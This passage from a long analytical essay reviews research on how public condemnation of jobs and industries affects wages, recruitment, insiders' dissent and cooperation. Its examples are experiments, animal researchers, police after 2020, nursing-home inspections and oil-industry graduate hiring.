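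Workers in the harmful job paid for the better outcome about 34% of the time, twice the rate in the beneficial job. Schneider and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because the harmful job attracted less scrupulous people. Higher wages may explain part of the difference, since people with more money can more easily afford to be generous. Once the researchers accounted for wages, the difference shrank to about 10 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. They also suggest that workers in the harmful job may have wanted to make up for it, while those in the beneficial job may have felt they had already done their bit. These explanations are only possibilities, because the researchers thought of them after seeing the data. But the result suggests that some people who accept condemned work still care about its effects.

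That generosity was also very different from dissent. Workers chose how much money to move without their colleagues seeing, at a cost of 0.20 francs, and no manager could punish them. An engineer who reports a safety problem may lose her job and her colleagues' goodwill. An hour or two in a laboratory can't reproduce those risks, or the effect of hearing for ten years that one's work is shameful.

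### Pay and preferences outside the laboratory

To see whether disreputable work also pays more in ordinary life, Schneider and colleagues compared wages in the Swiss Labour Force Survey for 2010 to 2016 with ratings of each industry's perceived immorality. They first chose 20 industries, including weapons, tobacco, gambling and credit, and had 177 students rate them. After adjusting for characteristics such as age, experience and managerial duties, wages were 14.8% higher for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings varied) of perceived immorality.

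Researchers who pick the industries for a study might unintentionally choose ones that fit their theory, so the team asked assistants who didn't know the research question to select 50. The estimate fell to 7.4% using ratings from another group of students, and to 9.1% using ratings from 303 people who broadly represented German- and French-speaking Switzerland.

These figures come from tens of thousands of observations of real wages, which suggests that the laboratory result isn't just due to small stakes. But they can't show that bad reputations caused the higher pay. Weapons makers and lenders may pay more because they are more profitable or need skills that the survey didn't measure. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of industries, as the drop from 14.8% to between 7% and 9% shows. And because the figures compare industries at roughly one time, they don't show what happens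 to pay when a respectable industry becomes disreputable.

The wage data also don't show which people take the jobs. To study this, Schneider and colleagues used a questionnaire that participants in the UNICEF experiment had filled in several days before coming to the laboratory. Participants stated how willing they would be to work in the 20 industries and for 26 well-known companies, before any mention of morality. People who later lied for money in the dice game were relatively more willing to work for companies and industries that others considered immoral. Those who more often took the harmful laboratory job had also been more willing to work in such industries. This makes it more plausible that the sorting extends beyond the laboratory, though people who say they would work for a tobacco company may not actually join one.

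The economist Robert Frank made a similar argument decades earlier in *What price the moral high ground?* (1996). He imagined two identical jobs writing advertisements, one for a product that causes serious health problems and the other for the charity United Way. He took the extra pay the first job would have to offer as a measure of how much people care about others.

Frank tested this with data on college graduates and concluded that even crude measures of moral satisfaction explained more of the differences in their pay than the usual measures of skill and education. According to IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, the data combined Cornell University graduates' salaries, employers, courses and grades with a separate survey of how socially responsible people thought various jobs and employers were. Jobs rated more responsible paid substantially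 less. Men and women gave up similar amounts of pay, but Frank found that women were more likely to choose such jobs. A campaign against an industry might therefore put off more women than men, though his data can't establish that.

Frank also asked students how much extra pay they would need to work for a disreputable employer. Such answers are weaker evidence than wages, because a student can name a large sum without turning down an actual offer. She may also want to look principled, or not know what she would choose once she had a student loan to repay. The answers help show which employers people dislike, but researchers probably shouldn't use them to predict how much a company's wage bill would rise.

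Employers have long believed that their reputations affect hiring. Frank quotes an electrical industry executive on recruitment after a price-fixing scandal: "The students really quiz us since the indictments." The students wanted to know whether the collusion had stopped. This was an event stigma, so the company at least had a way to reassure them.

### Gaining and losing a good image

Most field experiments on employers' reputations have looked at good publicity, perhaps because it is easier for researchers to advertise a company's charity work than to damage its name. An advantage of these experiments is that applicants think they are dealing with an ordinary employer and have real money at stake.

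Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. She offered a one-minute job interpreting an image and asked workers which payments they would accept, up to 30 cents. She then drew a payment at random, and only workers who had said they would accept that amount could do the job. This gave them a reason to answer honestly, because asking for too much could lose them the work.

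Workers who had first read about the company's donations to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for those who had read nothing. With 434 workers in the analysis, this was only weak evidence of a difference. The response was much stronger among people with perfect approval ratings from earlier employers. They asked for about 7 cents more than other workers when neither group had read the message, but less than 1 cent more when both had.

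Burbano ran another experiment with a real start-up on Elance, a site for freelancers. Applicants for data-entry work who read that the company wanted to help the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among the others. However, there were only 79 bidders, and a few very high bids had a large influence on the result. When she left out extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the bidders, the gap was about $28 to $33. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, so social responsibility may not explain the whole effect.

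A larger experiment measured who applied. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a data-entry company and advertised in 12 American cities. They sent further details to 1,103 people who had replied to the advertisement, offering each a randomly assigned wage of $11 or $15 an hour. Half the versions of the letter added four sentences saying that some clients worked for charitable causes, such as education for poor children, and that the company charged those clients only what the work cost.

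| Hourly wage | Applied after the neutral letter | Applied after the letter about charitable clients |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

Overall, the four sentences increased applications by about 24%, three-quarters of the effect of the extra $4 an hour. They also changed who applied. Hedblom and colleagues hired 170 people and estimated that those who had received the charitable letter took about 15% less time per task than the other recruits and were slightly more accurate. A good image could therefore bring a company better workers as well as more applicants.

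None of these field experiments tested what happens when a company loses its good name, so they don't show that it would get 24% fewer applications or that its workers would be slower. The gun experiment suggests that condemnation and praise may not have equal and opposite effects. People wanted more money to do work they thought was wrong than to do morally neutral work, but they didn't accept measurably less to do work they thought was right.

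In the field experiments, however, workers did accept less pay from a company with a good image. Burbano's survey of her Mechanical Turk workers suggests a possible explanation. Those who took the donations as a sign that the company would treat workers well asked for less money. Once she accounted for this belief, feeling good about the donations had no clear link to the pay workers asked for. An anonymous online employer might refuse to pay, so even a selfish worker has reason to accept less from one that seems honest. In the gun experiment, by contrast, the computer paid everyone according to fixed rules.

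If this is right, a campaign's effect on recruitment will depend on what applicants learn from it about the employer. News that a company lied about its products may make them wonder whether it will also lie to them about promotions or safety at work. An argument that the company's product damages the climate gives them less reason to worry about how it treats staff. Current employees can judge that treatment from experience, so a damaged image may put off applicants more than it drives out staff.

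### Criticism from members and outsiders

People who have already taken a job have to decide whether to believe those who condemn it. In *"It's OK if we say it, but you can't"* (2002), the social psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues Oppes and Svensson had people read criticism of a group they belonged to. People resisted the same remarks more when they were attributed to an outsider than when they were attributed to a member of the group. Hornsey calls this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

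A critic's motive seemed to matter more than how well they knew the group. Hornsey and Imani (2004) told Australians that a foreign critic had lived in Australia for years, but this did not make up for being foreign. People tended to assume that a fellow member wanted to help the group, and they became less tolerant of a member who didn't seem to care about it.

If this effect holds at an oil company, staff would find a colleague who worries about emissions more persuasive than a protester with the same facts. Learning more about drilling might not make the protester much more persuasive. A former employee could fall somewhere in between, depending on whether her old colleagues think she still wants the company to do well. As with the rejection-identification model, applying the effect to jobs is a guess, because staff chose their employer and may already dislike it.

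If the effect does hold at work, losing conscientious staff does more harm to the campaigners' cause, because the people whom condemnation puts off are also the ones whose criticism the remaining staff would be most likely to accept. But agreeing with a colleague's criticism in private is easy, and a persuaded employee still has to decide whether to repeat it to her manager.

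## Surveys of condemned professions and records of cooperation

People who experiment on animals, police a city or run a nursing home have often heard the public condemn their work. Researchers have surveyed some of them and checked official records to see what others did. Call-centre staff face milder stigma, since people look down on their job without thinking it immoral. These groups are relevant here because outsiders thought badly of their work, whether or not the outsiders were right.

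### Animal researchers

The journal Nature has twice polled biomedical scientists about animal experiments, which animal-rights groups have long campaigned to end. *Scientists share thoughts on animal research* (Ainsworth, 2006) reported on the first poll, which 1,682 people answered online and anonymously. About half of them worked with animals. *Animal research* (Cressey, 2011) presented the second, which had 980 respondents, including 689 who did animal experiments. The table combines Cressey's figures with the full 2006 results in Nature's *Scientists' attitudes to animal research*.

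| Answer | 2006 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal researchers with ethical misgivings | 149 of 833 (18%) | 107 of 689 (16%) |
| Animal researchers who felt free to discuss ethical concerns with peers or superiors | 791 of 843 (94%) | 641 of 689 (93%) |
| All respondents who thought it was hard to voice a nuanced opinion | 1,130 of 1,598 (71%) | 711 of 980 (73%) |
| All respondents who thought their country's rules on animal research were not strict enough | 259 of 1,592 (16%) | 175 of 980 (18%) |

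Over 90% of the animal researchers felt free to discuss their concerns with colleagues, while over 70% of all respondents thought nuanced opinions were hard to voice. These results may differ partly because people who did no animal experiments, 30% of the 2011 respondents, answered only the second question. Scientists may also talk openly with colleagues but be careful in public. The results therefore don't show that activism had silenced people inside their own laboratories.

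The two polls also attributed the difficulty to different causes. The 2006 question was whether the animal-rights movement made it hard to voice a nuanced opinion, so anyone who blamed somebody else could say so only in a comment. One neuroscientist, who studied human volunteers, was more worried about fellow scientists than about activists, and wrote that "there is an unwillingness among the community to ask itself hard questions". The 2011 question attributed the difficulty to "polarized views" without specifying whose.

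This is only one person's comment, but it describes how a doubter would experience closing ranks, with the pressure coming from colleagues rather than protesters. The 2006 poll gives it some indirect support, since 71% of respondents wanted more discussion of animal use within the biomedical community, though they may just have wanted better arguments against activists.

The 2011 figure of 16% with misgivings probably understates how many animal researchers had doubts. When asked whether they had ethical concerns about the role of animals in their current research, 226 of the 689 (33%) said yes. Only 107 said they had ever had misgivings in their career. Many apparently took "misgivings" to mean something stronger than "concerns", so about half as many reported them.

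Of the 107 with misgivings, 54 had changed what they were doing as a result. Activists' direct effect looks smaller. Among the animal researchers, 169 said that activism had harmed them or someone they knew, and 26 of these had changed the direction or practice of their research, which is 15% of those who reported harm and 4% of all the animal researchers. Activists may also have caused some of the misgivings, by persuading scientists or making them think harder about their work, but the poll had no question about where the misgivings came from.

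Animal researchers often faced more than condemnation. According to extracts from the 2011 article in First Things' *Animal Researchers Poll*, respondents described protests outside laboratories, death threats, vandalism and bombs. One American academic became much less willing to study primates after violent protests. A scientist who changes course because she fears for her children may not have been shamed, and the poll can't separate the effects of fear from those of shame.

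Of the 291 respondents who did no animal experiments, 179 (62%) had ethical concerns about using animals in research, and 84 said their concerns had influenced their choice of research. Scientists with ethical concerns seem to have been more likely to avoid animal experiments, although some of the difference in concern between those who used animals and those who didn't could have arisen afterwards, if scientists who began using animals grew comfortable with it.

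Sorting may also help explain why so few animal researchers had misgivings. Some had doubts and stayed, including an immunologist working on HIV vaccines who felt uncomfortable about primate research but knew that vaccines rarely reached human trials without it. Someone who thinks the work is both unpleasant and necessary may never object to anything in particular.

These percentages come from people who chose to answer. Nature e-mailed about 20,000 biologists in 2011, and fewer than 5% replied. Respondents could enter a draw for £100 of shopping vouchers. The 2006 poll was open to the journal's registered readers for four days, and Nature warned that it was not a rigorous study. Scientists with strong feelings were probably keener to take part, while those most afraid of activists may not have trusted the promise of anonymity. The two polls' similar results are only mildly reassuring, since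 both drew on much the same kind of reader.

The polls show little sign of a profession united against regulation. Most respondents thought the rules were about right. In 2006, slightly more thought them too lax than too strict, and in 2011 the two groups were almost equal. But answering an anonymous poll is much easier than helping an inspector or responding to a critic, so these results are limited evidence of cooperation.

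Openness towards the public was a bigger problem. In 2006, about 11% of animal researchers said their institution encouraged them not to talk to the public about their work. In interviews for *Perceptions of laboratory animal facility managers regarding institutional transparency* (2021), one participant said they knew nobody in the profession whose friend or partner knew what they did all day. Staff at Spanish laboratories also rarely talked about their jobs, according to *Working with laboratory rodents in Spain* (2021). This secrecy spares workers arguments with friends who would object to their jobs, but it also means they seldom hear criticism from people who like them.

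The managers disagreed about whether secrecy protected them. One feared that openness would bring protesters and vandals, while another had seen less activism since the university began to publish its inspection reports and the number of animals it used. Colin Blakemore, who ran Britain's Medical Research Council and had been a target of extremists, told Ainsworth that scientists who spoke out did not suffer for it. British organisations later became more open. Times Higher Education's *Why animal researchers are ending their silence* described the launch of the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, in which universities, charities and drug companies undertook to acknowledge their animal research and answer questions about it. Decades of condemnation had not made the profession permanently uncooperative, although this openness also gave it a chance to defend itself.

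### Police officers and public hostility

The largest survey on this subject covers American police. *Feeling Blue* (Marier and Moule, 2019) used answers from 12,376 sworn officers to test the old idea that police develop a protective culture because they think the public dislikes them. Officers who perceived more public antipathy reported more social isolation and more solidarity with their work group. They were also more cynical about the public and more favourable to coercion.

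Closing-ranks theories predict this pattern, and with so many officers it is unlikely to be due to chance. But Marier and Moule compared different officers at one time, so they can't tell whether the sense of public hostility or the reliance on colleagues came first. An officer who thinks the public hates the police and who trusts only his colleagues may have withdrawn because people insulted him. Or he may always have been suspicious, and now mistake a passer-by's blank look for contempt. He may also work in a violent district, where residents are more hostile and he has to depend more on his partner. A larger survey of the same kind would have the same problem.

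Police culture may affect what officers perceive. The survey was part of the National Police Research Platform, and a summary of the project's findings in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Lorie Fridell* notes that police on average underestimate how much their community supports and trusts them. An isolated and cynical workforce might make that mistake, but so might anyone whose job is to deal with people in crisis. In either case, officers' beliefs about public opinion aren't a good measure of how much condemnation they face.

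Solidarity among officers could be harmless, or even useful, if they still reported misconduct. Shernock (1990), in *Effects of Patrol Officers' Defensiveness Toward the Outside World*, came closer to measuring dissent. He asked 177 patrol officers in four north-eastern states which kinds of misconduct were bad enough to justify breaking the "code of silence", the norm against reporting a colleague. His results suggested that better trust between police and public might make officers less tolerant of colleagues' misconduct, while reducing solidarity might not. If so, critics could get more dissent without weakening officers' solidarity. However, the officers filled in the questionnaires around roll call, sometimes after a supervisor had handed them out, which may have made them less candid about what they would report. The survey also has the same problem with cause and effect as Marier and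 Moule's.

A better approach is to question the same people more than once. Schuck and Rabe-Hemp (2022), in *Breaking the Code of Silence*, followed 654 recruits through several American police academies and found that their adherence to the code of silence grew stronger during training. Changes in recruits' views on the code tended to accompany changes in their attitudes to the community, their familiarity with their agency's policies, how serious they thought the misconduct was and what discipline they expected. They were not linked to changes in job satisfaction or in how fairly recruits thought their organisation treated people.

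Following recruits over time addresses one alternative explanation for Dan, that suspicious people join the police with both attitudes already in place. That would not explain why the two attitudes changed together during training. But the changes could still have a common cause, such as an instructor who tells stories about ungrateful citizens and also teaches recruits never to inform on a colleague. The study also measured what recruits thought of the community, not what the community thought of them, so it is only indirect evidence about condemnation.

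Still, the academy results suggest that an employer has a good deal of control over whether staff will report each other. Recruits were learning the code from people inside the organisation, before most of them could have faced many hostile crowds. Schuck and Rabe-Hemp recommend that academies present the community positively and stress the importance of reporting misconduct. If they are right, critics might encourage more dissent by pressing for changes in training and discipline than by telling recruits that the police are rotten.

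Officers do sometimes condemn a colleague publicly. After the Minneapolis officer Derek Chauvin murdered George Floyd in May 2020, 14 officers from the same department signed an open letter saying that Chauvin "failed as a human", and the chief of police later testified against him. These officers spoke out during the largest protests their profession had ever faced. They may have been brave, but they were criticising one man's act rather than accepting a charge against all police.

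Public hostility may also affect some officers' work more than others'. Shefali Patil, a management researcher at the University of Texas, had experts rate 794 videos from officers' body cameras. According to UT News' *Empathetic Police Are Less Effective in the Face of Public Criticism*, officers who favoured a compassionate approach to justice got lower ratings if they felt the public didn't appreciate them. Officers who favoured punishment performed about as well whether they felt appreciated or not.

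Patil and her colleague David Lebel found something similar when they surveyed 183 police officers and 238 firefighters. Texas McCombs' *Police Become Less Proactive with Increased Public Scrutiny* reports that people who cared about others were usually keener to help, but were less likely to do more than their job required if they thought the public did not understand its difficulties. These results suggest that criticism which feels ignorant or ungrateful may discourage the compassionate, helpful officers whom police critics presumably want, although again the researchers measured how officers felt and did not vary the criticism.

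### Why people in the same job react differently

Shantz and Booth (2014), in *Service employees and self-verification*, found that there may be no typical response to stigma, although theories about condemned workers tend to predict one. They surveyed a British call centre, where 143 of 230 employees replied. The stigma was about low status. Employees rated how far they agreed, for example, that most outsiders have trouble seeing call-centre workers as equals. They also answered questions about their self-esteem, emotional stability, competence and control over their lives, which psychologists combine into a score called core self-evaluation.

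Shantz and Booth started from self-verification theory, the idea that people want others to see them as they see themselves. A confident person who thinks the public looks down on her job can resolve the conflict between that view and her own by deciding that the job isn't part of who she is. Someone with a low opinion of himself has no such conflict, and the theory suggests that he will even find the public's opinion reassuring, because it makes the world predictable.

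The results fitted this surprisingly well. Employees who were more aware of the stigma identified less with their occupation if they had high self-evaluations and more if they had low ones, with nearly equal and opposite slopes (−0.26 and 0.28). Among employees with low self-evaluations, those more aware of the stigma also found their work more meaningful and reported less daydreaming, lateness and slacking.

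Among confident employees, stigma was associated with less meaning and more slacking only when self-evaluations were very high, at two standard deviations above average. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about three of the roughly 130 people in the analysis would have been that confident, so this part of the result is close to guesswork. The survey also covered one employer at one time, and employees who already dislike the job may be quicker to notice that others look down on it.

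Averages in other surveys could hide a similar reversal. If half of a workforce grows more attached to its occupation and the other half less, the average will hardly change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the stigma had no effect. A campaigner could make the same mistake about a company that seems unaffected.

It is less clear whether the pattern applies to moral condemnation. Someone may accept the idea that her job is menial but not the idea that it kills people. If the pattern does apply, confident employees will be the first to detach themselves from a condemned occupation. They are probably also more willing to argue with a manager, so their detachment would be another way for a company to lose the employees most likely to dissent. Shantz and Booth mention an earlier study in which university office workers who were more conscious of their occupation's stigma more often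 intended to leave, and then did.

### Nursing homes and their inspectors

Surveys can establish what condemned workers say about their critics, but not whether they cooperate. Some of the best evidence on cooperation comes from Australian nursing homes in the late 1980s. After scandals about the treatment of residents, the federal government introduced 31 standards of care and sent teams to check whether homes met them. The teams' records show whether each home improved between inspections.

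In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) used these records to test the theory of reintegrative shaming. They interviewed inspectors about their attitudes to the job and divided the teams into three kinds. Reintegrative teams believed in making their disapproval clear while treating managers as people who could put things right. Tolerant teams believed in being understanding about violations. Stigmatising teams took a harsher view of people who broke the rules.

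Compliance improved significantly in homes visited by reintegrative teams. It fell by about the same amount in homes visited by stigmatising teams, and results for homes visited by tolerant teams were in between. If respect were all that mattered, the tolerant teams should have done as well as the reintegrative ones. Their weaker results suggest that managers responded to disapproval, provided that the inspectors didn't treat them as bad people.

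Reintegrative shaming worked better where the nursing home and the inspection team depended on each other. According to a summary of the study in Braithwaite's *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, shaming had no effect where they did not. A director of nursing who expects to deal with the same inspector next year has good reason to care what the inspector thinks. Campaigners are usually strangers to the staff, so even a respectful campaign may achieve less than a respectful inspector.

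The study did not assign inspectors to homes at random, so inspectors may have become hostile because they were dealing with managers who were already getting worse. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994), a related analysis of the same programme, shows that inspectors did act with more distrust towards homes that were untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care. But homes whose inspectors trusted them also tended to improve, which fits the idea that managers repay good will. The two influences could easily reinforce each other, with a bad inspection making a manager defensive and her defensiveness making the next inspection worse.

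The compliance scores also came from inspectors, who may look harder for faults in a home they think badly of. So some of the apparent decline could reflect stricter inspection rather than worse care.

The threat of punishment doesn't seem to explain much of the difference in compliance between nursing homes. Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* drew on interviews with 410 nursing-home chief executives. Those who thought inspectors were likely to detect violations complied somewhat better, but believing that punishment was likely or severe made no measurable difference. However, the government had only a narrow range of penalties, so this result may not apply to a regulator that can close a company down.

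Even with these weaknesses, the nursing-home study is stronger evidence on cooperation than any of the surveys, because it recorded how people's conduct changed after they met actual critics. It does not show that public stigma makes a whole industry less cooperative, since all of the homes had been through the same scandals and the study compared how individual inspectors behaved afterwards. It is relevant to people who deal directly with insiders, such as regulators and auditors, who could lose cooperation by treating a manager as a villain even when they are right about the faults.

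### Police stops after the 2020 protests

After George Floyd's murder, protesters across the United States demanded that police use less force, stop fewer people or, in some cases, be abolished. In *The George Floyd Effect*, Roman, Fredriksson and colleagues (2025) used daily records of police stops of drivers and pedestrians in four cities to estimate how far the number of stops jumped or fell when the local protests began. Because they focused on the days just before and after, slower changes such as the spread of COVID-19 should have little effect on the estimates.

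Stops fell in every city.

| City | Stops per day before the protests | Immediate fall | Change in the gap between Black and white stop rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 347 traffic | Almost 100% | Widened for about 10 days |
| Los Angeles | 1,379 traffic, 516 pedestrian | 90% traffic, 47% pedestrian | Narrowed briefly |
| Philadelphia | 818 traffic, 176 pedestrian | 26% traffic, 10% pedestrian | Narrowed for at least 50 days |
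| Seattle | 11 (all stops on suspicion of a crime) | 83% | Narrowed for at least 50 days |

Some of the immediate fall may have occurred because officers were busy with the protests. But when Roman and colleagues left out the first 100 days, stops were still lower than before. Emergency call records from two cities also indicated that the public's reluctance to call the police could not explain the whole decline.

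The researchers found no reliable evidence that the protests or the fall in stops had increased violent crime in any of the four cities, although many people had feared it would rise if officers withdrew. Violent crime seemed to rise in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, but the increases disappeared when the researchers accounted for existing trends and other influences.

Whether the fall in stops counts as cooperation depends partly on why officers made fewer of them. Some may have accepted that they had been stopping too many people. Others may have done less because the criticism angered them, which criminologists call "dissent shirking". Officers may also have been exhausted, or afraid of ending up in a viral video.

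Roman and colleagues looked for signs of restraint in the stops that remained. Officers exercising restraint should have dropped the least justified stops first, so that a larger share of the rest would lead to an arrest or turn up drugs, weapons or other contraband. The share ending in arrest rose in all four cities and stayed higher, but the rate at which officers found contraband or other evidence of wrongdoing showed no lasting improvement in any of them. The researchers judged the change mostly beneficial in Seattle and Philadelphia and mostly not in Los Angeles and Austin.

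Better stops are weak evidence that officers' motives have improved. Suppose that officers make 100 stops a day. Forty are on strong suspicion and lead to 8 arrests, while 60 are on a hunch and lead to 2, so the overall arrest rate is 10%. If officers stop acting on hunches, 8 of the remaining 40 stops end in arrest, and the rate doubles to 20%. An officer who agrees with the protesters would make this change, but so would a resentful officer who has decided to do only what he has to, because he can't easily ignore an apparent burglary. If the stops made on a hunch had been mainly of Black residents, racial gaps would also narrow in both cases.

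Roman and colleagues say they cannot determine the motive, but they found little evidence that officers were responding to the protesters' demands. They had expected the more constructive response in Austin and Los Angeles, where city leaders quickly backed the protesters and moved to cut police budgets, but the results were better in Seattle and Philadelphia. They suggest that Seattle's police leaders may have organised the change, but did not test this.

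San Diego's leaders, by contrast, supported the police and added $27 million to their budget. Stops fell there too, but returned to normal by the end of June 2020. Officers may have had less reason to withdraw because they felt supported, but they also had less reason to reform because nobody in charge was asking them to. This comparison therefore can't separate the explanations either.

Researchers could learn more by studying tasks that no protester wanted officers to neglect. If police also became slower to answer emergency calls, or less willing to give evidence to misconduct investigators, withdrawal would be the better explanation. If they only cut back on speculative stops, restraint would be more likely. Protesters who mainly wanted fewer encounters with the police may not care which it was, but an officer who makes fewer stops because he is afraid of being filmed has no more reason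 than before to report a colleague.

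## Hiring, pay and resignations after public condemnation

Some police officers left their jobs in response to the 2020 protests. Policing is the best-measured case of how public condemnation affects a workforce, because American states keep records of who works as a police officer. The records for oil and tobacco are less complete, and both campaigners and companies have made claims that those records don't support.

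### Police resignations after 2020

In 2021 the Police Executive Research Forum, a membership organisation for police agencies, reported that resignations had risen by 18% in a year and retirements by 45%. Its figures came from 194 agencies that chose to answer a survey, and agencies that were losing staff probably had more reason to answer.

In *Elevated Police Turnover following the Summer of George Floyd Protests*, Mourtgos, Adams and Nix (2022) studied five years of staffing records from one large police department in the western United States. They fitted a statistical model to the number of resignations before the protests and used it to predict how many there would have been afterwards if the protests had not happened. This prediction is called a synthetic control, and they treated the difference between it and the actual number as the effect of the protests. Voluntary resignations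 were 279% above the prediction, or nearly four times as high. Retirements and dismissals did not change significantly.

This percentage is based on small numbers. The department had about 600 posts, and resignations rose from 19 in 2019 to 37 in 2020, an increase equal to 3% of the force. The researchers wrote in City Journal that the 279% refers to June to December. Even if all 37 officers resigned in those seven months, a 279% increase implies a prediction of only about ten resignations, slightly below the 2019 rate. Resignations had also doubled from 9 in 2017 to 18 in 2018, without protests on a similar scale. The synthetic control estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, unless the model accounts for it, and a great deal was changing in the summer of 2020.

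*Turnover in large US police agencies following the George Floyd Protests* (Adams, Mourtgos and Nix, 2023) examined 14 agencies, each with at least 100 officers, over the two years after the protests began. Eleven of them lost between 2.2% and 16% more of their officers than predicted. The other three were unaffected or did slightly better than expected. Nix's later review of the evidence, *What the Data Actually Show About the Post-2020 Police Staffing Crisis*, put the total at about 870 extra resignations and 559 extra retirements, which together equalled 5.4% of the agencies' authorised posts.

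National records show a much smaller rise in police departures. Grunwald (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Police Retention Crisis*, assembled the job histories of every officer in about 6,800 local agencies in 15 states, which together contain half the US population. According to Reason's summary, *Study: George Floyd Protests Did Not Cause Mass Exodus of Police Officers*, departures were less than 1% above their 2019 level in 2020 and 18% above it in 2021, but about a third of the 2021 increase continued a trend that had started long before the protests. The cumulative effect by the end of 2021 was a workforce about 1% smaller. Most of the extra leavers had left policing, at least for a while, rather than moving to another department.

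The delay in resignations until 2021 could mean that the protests had little to do with them. American job openings rose by 70% that year, which gave people in many occupations a reason to quit. But the delay is also consistent with the protests driving officers out, because an officer who felt humiliated in June 2020 would still have needed another job, and few employers were hiring during the first months of the pandemic.

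Grunwald also compared departures with attendance at more than 9,800 protests in the summer of 2020. He found no evidence that the most intense local protests caused agencies to lose more officers. This counts against the idea that local protests drove officers out, but it is weaker evidence about condemnation in general, because officers in quiet suburbs saw the same video of Floyd's death and heard the same slogans on television. If national hostility made officers everywhere a little more likely to leave, comparing towns wouldn't reveal it. Grunwald could not test for hostility directly, and he suggested several other possible causes, including burnout during the pandemic and a large generation of officers reaching retirement age.

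Nix accepts Grunwald's figures but thinks the 1% national loss obscures larger losses at some big agencies. Among agencies with 500 or more officers, 29% had lost at least 5% of their staff by the end of 2021, and these agencies police millions of people. He also argues that small departments, where little changed, dominate the average. This is only partly right. A small national loss can include serious local ones, but the 1% counts officers, not agencies, so Chicago's police already affect it far more than a rural sheriff's office with 12 staff.

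The western department was unlikely to be typical. Nix and his colleagues warned from the start that they had studied a single agency, in a city with particularly intense unrest. Anyone who applied its 279% figure to the whole country would have expected staffing to collapse in a year when national departures hardly changed. The same mistake is easy to make with other condemned industries. Journalists and researchers often take an interest in an employer because people are leaving it, so the first well-documented case will tend to be extreme.

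### Which officers left

*Can't Wait to Retire* (Filosa, 2025) used Californian records to separate the possible causes, covering more than 44,000 officers at 392 agencies who had joined before 2013 and had at least five years' experience. Among those too young to draw a pension, the share leaving each year rose by 1.4 percentage points (70%) between 2019 and 2022, from about 19 in 1,000 to 33 in 1,000. Those who left gave up some of the best police pay in the country, so they must have had a fairly strong reason to go or a good alternative.

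Filosa then compared police officers with firefighters employed by the same 163 towns and cities. Both groups had dangerous jobs and similar pensions, and both went through the same pandemic and hiring boom. Between the 2019–20 and 2021–22 financial years, the annual exit rate rose by 2.0 percentage points among police below retirement age, but by only 0.3 points among firefighters. The pandemic and the economy are therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase among police.

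Something about policing made the difference, but not necessarily condemnation. Between 2019 and 2021, California set a stricter legal standard for deadly force, gave a state agency the power to bar officers from the profession and removed some of their protection from lawsuits. An officer might resign because she feared being sued, whatever the public thought of her. Filosa treats protests, hostility and new laws together as the "police climate", so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. In a survey that Filosa cites, 51% of officers agreed that the public reaction to Floyd's murder had made them reconsider their careers. Hostility therefore probably mattered, although far more officers thought about leaving than left.

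The increase in departures was 1.1 percentage points larger among white officers than among their nonwhite colleagues at the same agencies in 2022. It was also 0.6 points larger among Republicans than among other officers. Surveys of the public find that white people and Republicans are more likely to oppose police reform. If these officers left because they rejected the criticism, the protests drove out some of the people least likely to carry out the changes protesters wanted. The usual worry about condemnation is the opposite, that it drives out an employer's internal critics.

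Police reform may be a special case, however, because the new laws changed what officers were allowed to do, which made the job less attractive to people who had liked it as it was. An oil engineer who thinks climate protesters are wrong can carry on drilling as before, and has no such reason to leave. Race and party are also only rough guides to an officer's beliefs. In Grunwald's national records, separation rates were slightly higher in relative terms among women and Black officers, so the Californian pattern may not hold elsewhere.

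The fall in police staffing may not have lasted either. RTI International, a research institute, notes that more recent surveys suggest staffing is returning to its pre-2020 level.

### The 61% fall in oil and gas recruits

Mrówczyńska, a campaigner against fossil fuels, wrote in *Divestment is not enough. Cambridge University's careers service must be fossil-free* that the number of graduates going into oil and gas fell by 61% between 2016 and 2019. A 2019 article carried by the trade news site Energy Voice gave the same percentage for an earlier period. It used data from Britain's Higher Education Statistics Agency, which showed that the number of graduates going into oil and gas exploration had fallen by 61% in four years, reaching its lowest level in 2017 since records began in 2012. The fall therefore ran from about 2013 to 2017.

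The oil price collapsed in the middle of that period. Companies cut jobs, and their graduate hiring halved in two years. If the number of recruits drops from 100 to 50 because there are half as many jobs, only the further drop from 50 to 39 needs another explanation. This rough calculation suggests that most of the 61% decline could have happened even if students had wanted to work in oil as much as ever. Stigma is a more plausible explanation for the later part of the decline, because the number of recruits kept falling after the price began to recover.

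The campaign has kept using the number without this context. People & Planet, a student campaigning charity, wrote the *Fossil Free Careers SU Motion template* for students' unions to adopt. The template cites "a 2017 study" for a 60% fall, but its footnote leads to a reprint of the 2019 news story. In May 2025, when the newest data behind the figure were eight years old, Lancaster's students' union approved a motion containing the same sentence (Lancaster SU, *Fossil Free Careers*, 2025).

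Energy Voice's article contains some evidence of stigma. In a survey by a market research firm, 67% of students considered it unethical to do a job that contributed to climate change. A professor of geophysics at Manchester thought environmental concerns were the main thing putting people off. But the article's main example, an Oxford earth science student who planned to become a management consultant, said people were worried that there would be fewer jobs in future. A BP spokeswoman said the company had no difficulty attracting applications. A spokeswoman would be expected to say this, but applications are the right measure, because the number of hires also depends on how many people a company wants.

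### Petroleum engineers and the oil price

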